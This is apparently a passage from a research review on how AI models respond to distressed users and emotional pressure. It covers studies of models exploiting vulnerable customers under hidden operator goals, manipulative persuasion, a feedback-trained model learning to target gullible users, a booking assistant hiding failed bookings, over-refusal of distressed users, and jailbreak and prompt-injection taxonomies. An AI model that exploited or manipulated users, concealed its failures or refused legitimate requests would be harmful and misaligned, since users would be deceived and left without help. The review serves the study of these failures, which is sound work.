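The trained model's results are hard to reconcile. It complied with almost none of the requests on SORRY-Bench, yet with the generic prompt it refused only 15.0% of the harmful XSTest requests. Barmina and colleagues suggest that its training did not carry over beyond the five subjects it covered, but SORRY-Bench spans 44 categories of risk and should have exposed the same weakness. The two tests used different judge models, which may explain some of the gap.

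### When the user keeps pleading

Tang and colleagues note that current designs give little guidance on what a model should do when a user pushes back. Their study relied on people's accounts and written scenarios, while Li and colleagues and Barmina and colleagues tested single messages. None of the three studies measured what happens when someone responds to a supportive refusal with more distress.

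The closest evidence comes from conversations in which models offered comfort. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. The patients began with everyday worries and gradually demanded more. Each conversation stopped if the model gave an unsafe response, such as posing as a clinician or approving of self-harm.

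The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the simulated patient followed a fixed script, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted its pressure to the model's last response. The most common breach was a guarantee, such as a promise that the patient would definitely be fine. A supportive refusal could fail in the same way if the model declines the request but makes promises to comfort the person.

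Other research has tested whether models abandon an answer or opinion under pressure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that emotional wording added nothing to the effect of repetition. In 84.0% of the conversations where the model had given in by the end, it had done so right after the first push. If refusals work similarly, the response to the first plea matters most. However, agreeing with a user's answer is a much smaller step than providing forbidden help, so the comparison may not hold.

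*FIGS* (2026), another test of sycophancy, counts it as a failure when a model drops a stated position because the user insists or becomes upset, without learning anything relevant to the question. Under this rule, a model can become gentler as someone grows more distressed, but the distress alone shouldn't change its answer.

Researchers could test refusals directly by starting every conversation with the same harmful request, followed by a prewritten refusal that is either curt or supportive. The user would then plead, calmly repeat the request or add relevant information. If the model complied sooner after a supportive refusal than after a curt one when the user pleaded, but not when the user calmly repeated the request, that would be good evidence that the refusal's warmth had made pleading more effective.

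### Consoling and helping

Suppose a man writes that his former piano teacher is ill, that he has been crying all morning, and that he needs her home address so he can thank her. He may be a grateful pupil or someone she is avoiding. His message doesn't show which, so the model shouldn't help him find the address.

A curt refusal would be "I can't help with that." This protects the teacher, but he doesn't learn why the model refused or what else he could do.

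A response that only consoles might be "I'm so sorry. She clearly meant a great deal to you. Be gentle with yourself today." It is kinder, but it doesn't mention the address, so he may not realise that the model has refused. It also doesn't help him thank her. Miao and colleagues recorded responses like this even to harmless requests.

A better response declines one part of the request and helps with the rest: "I'm sorry. That's hard news. I can't help find her home address, because that's for her to share, but the music school where she taught may be able to forward a letter. You could begin, 'I still play the waltz you taught me, and I wanted to thank you.' Would you like to add a memory from your lessons?"

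He can write to her today without learning her address, which protects her if he isn't sincere, and she can decide whether to reply. If he responds that he can't bear to wait, the model could help him plan a phone call to the school, but its answer about the address should stay the same.

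## Will a model discourage or exploit a vulnerable user when told to?

Many models will, although newer ones from some developers resist. In a November 2026 test, 14 of 15 models steered customers towards the option a company preferred, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The evidence comes from tests of selling, persuasion and disregard for users' wellbeing. No study covered here directly ordered a model to destroy someone's confidence.

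### A sales goal the customer can't see

A business that puts a chatbot on its website (an operator) writes a system prompt that its customers never see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that prompt includes a commercial goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without that goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, the model gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

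The researchers wrote 540 scenarios with two options each. They first recorded which option a model preferred, then made the other option the operator's goal. They also wrote customer messages in matched pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer was too anxious to think straight and the other was calm.

Two other models judged whether each reply pushed the operator's option and whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed. Exploiting meant using the disclosure as a reason for the customer to take that option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. Sympathy and plain explanations of cost did not count as exploiting.

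A reply can also use a customer's calm as a reason to decide now, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted the effect on the matched customers:

targeting = (rise in exploitation of vulnerable customers) − (rise in exploitation of matched customers)

Suppose that adding a goal raised exploitation from 2% to 15% for anxious customers and from 1% to 6% for calm ones. Targeting, the difference between these increases, would be 13 − 5 = 8 percentage points. The table gives the real results for the nine open models.

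| Instruction to the model | Pushed the operator's option (%) | Targeting of distress (points) | Targeting of money troubles (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9 | – | – |
| Goal | 54.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Goal, with points for success | 69.3 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| Goal, to be concealed | 26.2 | 0.4 | 10.2 |

None of these instructions told the model to exploit anyone. The version with points came closest, because it also asked the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Concealing the goal made models push less often and stop targeting distress, but they still used customers' money troubles as much as before.

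When given a plain goal, Google's Gemini models pushed the operator's option in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. For the newest Gemini model, targeting reached 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money.

Open models exploited customers slightly less when the customers said they understood little than when they said they understood a lot. The models also did not target customers who had nobody to talk to. But when they did use a customer's loneliness, they most often offered themselves as someone the customer could rely on.

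Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so it could rarely exploit anyone. GPT-5.4-mini is more informative because it pushed the option in 31.3% of replies. Yet a plain goal raised its exploitation 6.7 points less for customers short of money than for those with plenty, so a model can promote a company's option without exploiting a customer's poverty. In one reply, it advised a customer with little money not to buy the seat selection it had been told to sell.

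These were single replies to invented customers, and the researchers did not measure whether real people would follow the advice. However, Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which giving GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective made people's odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times as high. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Does naming the weakness make refusal more likely?

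Most results from the available experiments suggest that models are no more reluctant to work against someone they know to be vulnerable. These experiments measure how models treat such a person after accepting the task. Yildirim's finding that agents refused slightly more tasks when users disclosed a mental health condition might suggest some reluctance.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared how models tried to persuade a simulated person when they did and did not know the person's weaknesses. A judge model scored each unethical tactic from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Even when the goal was ethically neutral, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28 when it knew the weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07.

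The models also adapted to the target's kind of weakness. When pursuing unethical goals, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals against emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 against resilient ones. GPT-4o had a description of the person in both cases, so extra information alone can't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues measured refusals only when the persuader did not know the weaknesses, so they can't answer the question directly. Their results do show why a refusal rate is not enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the 472 unethical tasks than any of the other seven models, but it was among the heaviest users of unethical tactics in the tasks it accepted. (All eight models are now several generations old.)

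A direct test would instruct a model to talk someone into a purchase, with and without a line in the system prompt saying the person was recently bereaved. If the extra line made refusal more likely, the model would be treating grief as a reason to protect the person. A third version would mention something irrelevant, such as the person's taste in music, because even a bland biography can make refusal more likely.

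### Telling a model to disregard wellbeing

HumaneBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests a broader instruction, to disregard human wellbeing. Its developer, Building Humane Technology, gave 15 models 800 prompts about matters such as body image, unhealthy attachment and relationship stress, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. Each model responded with that instruction, with an instruction to prioritise wellbeing, and under its default settings. The scores covered eight principles, including honesty and respect for the user's attention, on a scale from −1 to 1.

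ForkLog reports that the protective instruction improved scores by 16% on average, while the harmful one made ten of the 15 models (67%) switch from helpful to harmful behaviour. It names GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the four that held up.

*A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* puts the share of models that turned harmful at 71% and lists only three that held up, leaving out GPT-5.1. The two accounts probably describe the same ten failures. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* refers to 14 models, and ten of 14 is 71%. Adding GPT-5.1 as a fifteenth model that passed would give the other account's figures.

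Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the lowest score, −0.94, on respecting users' attention and being transparent and honest. A score this low means that the instruction made the models treat users much worse.

The results show how easily an operator could make a model disregard users' wellbeing, but not whether vulnerable users fare worse than others. Testing that would require a matched version of each prompt from someone who wasn't struggling. Few businesses would openly tell a chatbot to ignore wellbeing, but Jiang and colleagues found that a more realistic instruction, to sell more vouchers, can have the same effect.

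### Persuading a person to do harm

A model may refuse to help with a harmful act but agree to talk someone else into it. For the Attempt to Persuade evaluation in *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated user of a given statement. GPT-4o played the user, who initially disagreed. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to persuade the user, regardless of whether it succeeded, since an attempt that fails with one person may work on another.

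On 100 plainly harmful topics, such as violence against strangers, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times. When the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Kowal and colleagues conclude that its safeguards covered harmful acts much better than harmful persuasion.

The source of the instruction may explain part of this gap. The order to persuade was in the system prompt, which models learn to give more weight, while the request for direct help came from the user. If so, this puts users at a disadvantage, because operators write system prompts.

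Among the other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on about 30% of the harmful topics, while o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused nearly all of them. The simulated users had no stated vulnerability, and many of the acts would mainly have hurt other people. The evaluation therefore shows that some models would try to persuade someone to do something harmful, but not that they would exploit a user's vulnerability.

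Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In two conditions, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions in one condition told it to use manipulative tactics, while those in the other left the tactics out and told it not to deceive.

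The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics, including guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies used at least one tactic when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The other 69.7% of replies weren't necessarily refusals, since a model can manipulate someone without using a tactic in every message.

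More manipulation did not reliably persuade more participants, and those whose conversations included appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move towards the model's position. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers recruited from the general public, and an appeal to guilt that irritates most people could still work on someone who already blames themselves.

### Exploitation without an instruction

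A model can also learn to exploit people without being told to. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of these users talked to it as they would to a therapist, for example about being tempted to take drugs, and approved of responses that encouraged them to do it.

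The model learned to give such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it continued to give everyone else sensible advice. It could target these users without being told explicitly that they were gullible.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a model harmed exactly the 2% of users who were susceptible, a check of 100 random conversations would find no harm about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A check that used only confident, independent users would find none. The trained models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

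Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. They found similar problems in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that such training can produce these problems but doesn't measure how often they have occurred in real products.

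In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of deployed AI companions reported that the companions claimed to need them and asked for reassurance that the users loved them. Some companions said that only they understood the user, and that family or friends did not. These accounts can't show whether the behaviour came from an operator's instructions, from training or from the role the user had given the companion.

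Dependence can develop less dramatically, when a chatbot does everything for someone. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored models for both helpful and harmful behaviour. According to MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, models showed the helpful behaviours in 69% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53%. Their most common weakness was supporting users' own learning and agency.

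### What the law and company rules forbid

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers exploitation that has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the ban applies only if all the conditions hold.

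Because of the words "or effect", a company could break the rule without intending to exploit anyone, for instance if its chatbot had learned to do so from user ratings. The ban covers using a system as well as selling it, so it can apply to the business that writes a harmful instruction.

But many of the replies that Jiang and colleagues collected would probably be legal under this article. Temporary anxiety, grief and self-doubt don't count as vulnerabilities unless they stem from one the article lists. Severe poverty may qualify as an economic situation, but a court might not consider the loss of $270 on an airline voucher significant harm. Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is, also requires significant harm. Ordinary consumer law may cover some of the replies that neither provision prohibits.

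Galli and Novelli criticise the Act for treating vulnerability as a trait of certain people, when anyone can become vulnerable in a conversation with an AI system, depending on how the system is designed. They propose reading "specific social situation" broadly enough to cover this. Their reading would protect a lonely person who had come to rely on an AI companion, but would make it harder for businesses to know in advance whom the ban covers.

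The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exempt lawful persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's summary, a system is likely to qualify if it operates transparently, supports free and informed consent and complies with other relevant laws. A chatbot with a hidden sales goal would probably not meet the transparency condition.

According to the Council of the EU, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and its enforcement rules since 2 August 2026. Enforcement could be difficult because outsiders usually see only the conversation. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished exploitative sales talk from other sales talk with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But when operators told models to conceal the goal, the same kind of detector could barely identify whether the push came from the operator or from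 the model itself, so a regulator would probably need to see the system prompt.

AI developers' own rules apply whether or not a user has one of the vulnerabilities listed in the Act. Under Claude's Constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' interests, for example by having it exploit their emotions or create false urgency. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for targeted manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

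Models may not follow such rules. Kowal and colleagues judged that the persuasion attempts they recorded clearly broke the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.1-sol's results are more encouraging, but Jiang and colleagues tested no Claude models, so their study can't show how well Anthropic's rule works in practice.

### Honest discouragement and undermining

A rule against undermining people shouldn't stop a model from giving them bad news. Suppose a woman with £9,000 in savings asks her bank's assistant about opening a café where the first year's rent is £14,000. The assistant can tell her that, given those figures, the plan will probably fail, and suggest a market stall as a cheaper way to start. Praising the plan to spare her feelings would be sycophantic, and she might lose her savings.

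Now suppose the bank wants to sell her a managed account, and the assistant replies that she has never been good with money and should leave decisions to the bank. She learns nothing about the café, and she trusts herself less and the bank more.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. She can check the rent, but she can't easily test the attack on her character, and it discourages her from trying.

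Honest advice can lower a person's self-efficacy as well as their confidence in a plan, so a rule that allowed criticism of plans but never of abilities would be too simple. For example, a driving instructor whose pupil has failed five mock tests should tell her that she isn't ready. This criticism is fair if the evidence supports it, and more useful if the instructor also explains what to practise.

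Discouragement can also be dishonest even when it is accurate. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned to hide technical failures. When it could not complete a booking, it sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, in one case by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Even if the forecast was terrible, the assistant raised it to avoid admitting that the booking had failed.

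The way Jiang and colleagues set operator goals suggests a practical check. A tester can ask the model the same question with and without the operator's instruction, and see whether the model discourages the user only when that serves the operator. The bank's assistant should warn the woman about the rent in both cases. If it questions her competence only when told to sell an account, the sales goal is the cause, rather than anything she has said.

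## How do safety evaluations test emotionally loaded requests?

Safety evaluations usually test distress and deception separately. Developers testing how a model supports people assume that a distressed user is sincere, while researchers testing jailbreaks assume that the user is an attacker. Both groups rarely report results for the same request with and without distress, so published scores provide little evidence of how distress affects refusals.

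### Persuasion without emotion

Three jailbreak benchmarks from 2024 remain common reference points, and all include persuasion. HarmBench compares 18 attack methods, one of which rewrites requests using the persuasion taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues. SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT each use five techniques from that taxonomy: logical appeal, evidence-based persuasion, expert endorsement, authority endorsement and misrepresentation. The taxonomy also includes negative emotional appeals, but neither SORRY-Bench nor StrongREJECT uses them, so neither has a separate score for emotion.

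In SORRY-Bench, persuasive rewrites made most models comply with harmful requests more often, but ciphers often reduced compliance because the models could not read them. HarmBench found that no attack worked on every model and no defence stopped every attack. A model's response to a claim of authority is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an emotional plea.

The most useful part of StrongREJECT here is its grader, which records whether the model refused, then scores how specific and convincing the response is. StrongREJECT introduced this method because earlier graders had counted vague or useless responses as successful attacks. Emotional prompts make that mistake more likely, since a model may respond to a plea with several kind paragraphs that contain no help.

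Over-refusal benchmarks have a similar gap. XSTest's questions, for example, are neutral in tone. Researchers who wanted emotional versions of these requests, such as Panda and Rai or Miao and colleagues, had to write their own.

### Emotional pressure in attack taxonomies

Newer taxonomies do include emotional pressure. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) introduced PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections, which are attacks where an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. PIAtlas has six classes, based on which part of the text the attacker changes. In the social engineering class, the attacker changes the reason to comply. Its seven techniques are emotional appeal, authority claims, urgency and threats, pretexts, commitment, social proof, and argument.

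Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and found social engineering in 29.5% of them. They also labelled 4,000 templates from a competition in which people could adapt their attacks to a live defence, and found it in 67%. This difference suggests that attackers rely on social engineering much more than benchmark designers do.

But most of this social engineering may involve no emotion. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, 89% of templates use social engineering, typically by claiming authority through a message that purports to come from the user. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped the benchmark templates by similarity, authority claims were typical of three of the ten groups, pretexts were typical of one, and emotional appeals were typical of none. A benchmark could therefore cover social engineering thoroughly without including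 any emotional appeals.

PIAtlas also leaves out some of the prompts most relevant to emotional manipulation. The plea about a grandmother doesn't count as an injection if the model has no system prompt, because there is no instruction to override. A frightening story placed before an unrelated request is also hard to classify, since it offers no reason to comply and doesn't tell the model to play a role.

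*AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes a guard model, a separate model that checks text for danger. The model labels each input on whether the content is unsafe and whether the user is trying to manipulate the system. For example, an order to ignore earlier instructions and just say hello is manipulative but safe, while a blunt request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe but not manipulative.

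This separation would be useful for classifying pleas. If a pupil begs a maths tutor for the full solution, the content of her request is harmless even if she is inventing her distress. A guard with only one label would either class her message with dangerous requests or leave the pressure unflagged. However, the ServiceNow team defines manipulation as malicious, and the guard receives the same words whether or not the pupil is sincere.

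In the training data, 77% of the about 93,000 manipulative examples were also unsafe, compared with 25% of the other examples. A guard trained on this data might therefore learn to treat pressure as a sign of dangerous content. Testing it on harmless requests with sincere-sounding pleas would show whether it had.

### Guard models and "social engineering"

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, ten of which were categorized as social engineering. The guards misjudged these ten prompts 84.4% of the time, and 82.2% of the time they let through a prompt that Young thought they should block. These percentages correspond to 76 and 74 out of 90 judgments, so they seem to cover nine of the ten models.

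The result may have nothing to do with emotion. In the published example of a social engineering prompt, the sender claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into a vendor database, but expresses no fear, sadness or need. It is also debatable whether a guard should block this message, because real suppliers ask such questions and a general answer would reveal little.

Guards did even worse on 28 prompts framed as business requests, with an error rate of 96.8%. Young wrote 145 new prompts in all, and most guards were much less accurate on these than on prompts from public collections. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the new prompts may simply be harder or different in style.

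Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B was the most accurate guard on the new prompts, getting 51.0% of them right, but it allowed only 64.1% of the harmless prompts in the whole test. Its higher score may partly reflect a tendency to flag prompts whether or not they are harmful, which would be a flaw in a guard that screens messages from anxious people.

Ten of Young's new prompts contained mental health crisis content, and the category sizes imply that Young expected guards to block all ten. If so, the test marked a guard wrong for letting a message from someone in crisis reach the model, even though blocking it could leave that person with no response. A better label for such messages would be "needs care", which would let the responding model decide what to withhold.

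### OpenAI's tests of distress

Developers test emotional conversations more thoroughly than the public benchmarks do, and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on how a model was tested before release. In October 2025, OpenAI reported its first scores for mental health and emotional reliance, which it defines as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance.

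Part of those gains may come from test selection, because OpenAI builds such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If it chose conversations partly because the August model had failed on them, that model was bound to score poorly, and almost any change would have looked like an improvement.

The first tests used fixed conversations. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.1 system card that these conversations were typically very long and contained bad responses from earlier models. These tests show whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, but the user's later messages stay the same whatever the new model writes.

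By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users who respond to the model. The table shows results from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for a ChatGPT update. Each figure is the percentage of the model's messages that did not break OpenAI's safety policies.

| Topic of conversation | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
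| Emotional reliance | 98.7 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Self-harm | 81.6 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

In simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in almost one in ten messages about self-harm, about three times as often as the June model. OpenAI calls the difference statistically significant, but says it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. Both results could be right, because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and most real ones are not. Serious failures may also have been too rare to show up in the trial with real users.

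OpenAI did not identify the fall in the emotional reliance score, from 98.9% to 96.1%, as statistically significant. A drop of that size would be significant in a simple statistical test with about 240 or more independent messages per model. The evaluation probably contained less independent evidence than that, perhaps because messages within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Changes of one or two points in these tables are therefore hard to interpret.

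Counting messages also doesn't show how failures are spread across conversations. If 99 messages in 1,000 break the rules, they could come from 99 conversations with one violation each or from a handful with many violations each, which would be much worse for a vulnerable user.

OpenAI ran separate tests for users under 18, with stricter standards than the tests for adults. The August model scored higher than the June model on eating disorders (80.8% compared with 63.5%) and about the same on self-harm and emotional reliance.

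All these scores measure only whether a response contains anything that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a model could score very well by giving distressed users curt refusals. OpenAI has to run another test to find over-refusal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how safely models handle harmful requests with how often they help with legitimate requests on sensitive or easily misread subjects. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures and was less likely to add judgmental caveats. However, a request on a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily come from a distressed user, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for people who say they are anxious, ill or desperate.

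OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. It ran the tests with and without a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models. Such a test could cover a user who mentions despair on Monday and calmly asks a dangerous question on Thursday, which tests of single messages would miss.

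GPT-6.2 Astra followed these gains in November 2026, but OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An adjustment like this could easily affect harmless requests too. To see whether it affects distressed users more than others, OpenAI would need to test both groups before and after the change.

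### Anthropic's tests of distress

Anthropic divides its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into three groups. The first contains requests that involve clear risk, such as a person in crisis asking about methods. The second contains harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The third contains ambiguous requests, including fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clear-risk requests and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones.

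That refusal rate is below one in a thousand, yet Opus 4.5 refused nearly half of the harmless agent tasks in Yildirim's experiment when the user disclosed a mental health condition. The two results are compatible because Yildirim's tasks were harmless versions of harmful ones, but they show that a very low refusal rate on one set of harmless requests guarantees little about the rate on another.

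Anthropic's later cards follow a similar plan. One card's contents list includes single harmful requests, single harmless requests and longer conversations, and has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. Results have not improved steadily. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal but some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. A business that uses either model with a different system prompt would presumably not get that improvement automatically.

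Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says that in longer conversations, Opus 5's responses were sometimes longer and more specific than they should have been when the aim was to reduce harm, for example to someone who will take a risk whatever the model says. A test that only checks whether the model refused could easily miss this kind of failure.

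*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz reports a similar trend in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests of distress could be especially distorted if a model detects that it is being tested. A simulated user who moves from loneliness to a dangerous question in six tidy messages may look like a test, and a model that detects this might be more careful than usual or treat the distress as fake. Researchers could check for this by comparing responses to invented messages with responses to real ones that users had agreed to share.

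### Sincere users in one test, attackers in the other

In the system cards, the jailbreak tests and the tests of emotional conversations mostly use different requests. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra concern biology, violence and cybersecurity, while its conversations about emotional reliance and eating disorders concern harm to the user. The tests with ambiguous intent, which include violence and self-harm, come closest to combining the two. But in those tests the user hides a dangerous aim that the model has to notice, whereas a user with an emotional pretext displays a need that may not exist.

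The scoring differs too. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker can adapt over several messages and try again, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. In the simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI measures the share of acceptable messages. If neither test includes tearful requests for something dangerous, a model could do well on both and still comply with the first one it receives.

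Safety evaluations can miss when a model wrongly refuses sincere users in distress. Suppose a developer notices that emotional pleas are getting past a model's refusals and trains the model to resist them. The jailbreak score improves, but the model may also start turning away frightened people with harmless questions. The emotional-support score may not change, because refusing a distressed person breaks no safety policy. The over-refusal score may not change either, because the users in that test aren't distressed.

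HumaneBench has a different limitation, since it varies the instruction to the model and keeps the user the same.

### A matched test

A better test would change only the words around the request. It needs both harmless and harmful requests, for the reasons given with the four-cell design. The table gives invented openings for one harmless request, about how to check that a reference letter is genuine. The harmful counterpart would be a request for help forging one.

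| Version | Opening sentence | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The letter came this morning and I have it here on my desk. | Baseline |
| Distressed | The letter came this morning and my hands are still shaking badly. | The user's distress |
| Helpless | The letter came this morning and I always get these things wrong. | The user's low self-efficacy |
| Discouraging | The letter came this morning and you will probably get this wrong. | Pressure on the model |
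| Biography | I work in a garden centre and I watch cricket most weekends. | Irrelevant personal detail |

All five openings are about the same length and come at the same point in the prompt. The biography serves as a control because personal details alone can change refusals. If refusals rose equally after the distressed opening and the biography, distress would probably not be the cause. The helpless opening tests self-doubt, which few experiments on users' feelings have examined, since most have focused on anxiety.

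Each version needs many different openings, spread evenly across the requests. With only one opening, a result might depend on an incidental word such as "shaking", much as the effect of Chen and colleagues' provocations depended on which sentence they used.

The grader would not have to decide whether the user was sincere. A forged reference does the same damage whoever asks for it, so the model should withhold it in all five versions, although it could be gentler in some. In all five, it should also explain how to check a letter. Requests that could endanger the user need separate tests, because a sign of despair may rightly change the answer to those requests.

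The test should continue for several turns. After the first response, the user would ask again, either calmly or with the same emotion as in the opening message, and the researchers would record when the model first complied. Conversations no longer match once the model's responses differ, so the researchers could insert the same prewritten refusal into every version, much as OpenAI inserted bad responses from earlier models.

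### How many requests it would take

Small effects need large tests. In the experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues, harmful compliance was about 1.6% after neutral texts and 2.6% after stressful stories. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of that size between two versions of a prompt. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is real (called the power of the test). The number of independent trials for each version is roughly

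*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0157 + 0.0253) / 0.01² ≈ 3,200

Each version needs about 3,200 trials. Five versions of the harmful requests would take 16,000 responses per model, and an equal number of responses to harmless requests would bring the total to 32,000. The test would be large but practical, since Meincke and colleagues ran nearly four times as many conversations in 2026.

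Researchers need more trials if they compare all four altered versions with the neutral one, because each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If they divide the 5% risk equally among the four comparisons, a standard precaution, they need about 4,600 trials for each version.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking 320 questions ten times each produces 3,200 responses, but if the correlation between responses to the same question were 0.5, they would give only as much information as about 580 independent responses. Adding new questions therefore gives much more information than repeating the same ones.

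Matching helps in the other direction. Because every request appears in every version, researchers can ignore the requests that get the same result each time and count only those that change. Young used a test of this kind, McNemar's test, to compare guard models on the same prompts. Here it would compare versions of a prompt. If *b* requests change from refusal to compliance when the opening changes, and *c* change the other way, the statistic is

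χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose distress makes a model comply with 14 more requests in every thousand and stop complying with 4 others. The net rise is still one percentage point, but about 1,400 matched requests would be enough to detect it. If the changes in both directions were as common as chance alone would produce, the requirement would return to about 3,200.

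Over-refusal is often easier to measure because it is more common. Detecting the 17-point rise that Miao and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B would take about 70 independent trials for each version. Detecting the four-point rise in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1,400, and they tested 128 requests. Matching would reduce the 1,400, but probably not to 128 unless nearly all the changes were in the same direction.

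### Checking the grades

Even a good automated grader can make a one-point effect hard to detect. Suppose it misses 6% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1.5% of safe ones, error rates like those Panda and Rai reported for their judge. If the true rates of harmful compliance were 1.6% for the neutral version and 2.6% for the emotional one, the grader would flag about 3.0% and 3.9% of responses. Half of the flagged responses to the neutral version would be false alarms, and researchers would need about 6,100 trials per version instead of 3,200 to detect the difference.

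The remedy that takes the least work is for people to read every response the grader flags. In a test of 3,200 trials, they would read around 100 to 125 responses for each version. Removing the false alarms would bring the requirement back down to about 3,400. People should also read a random sample of the responses the grader passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

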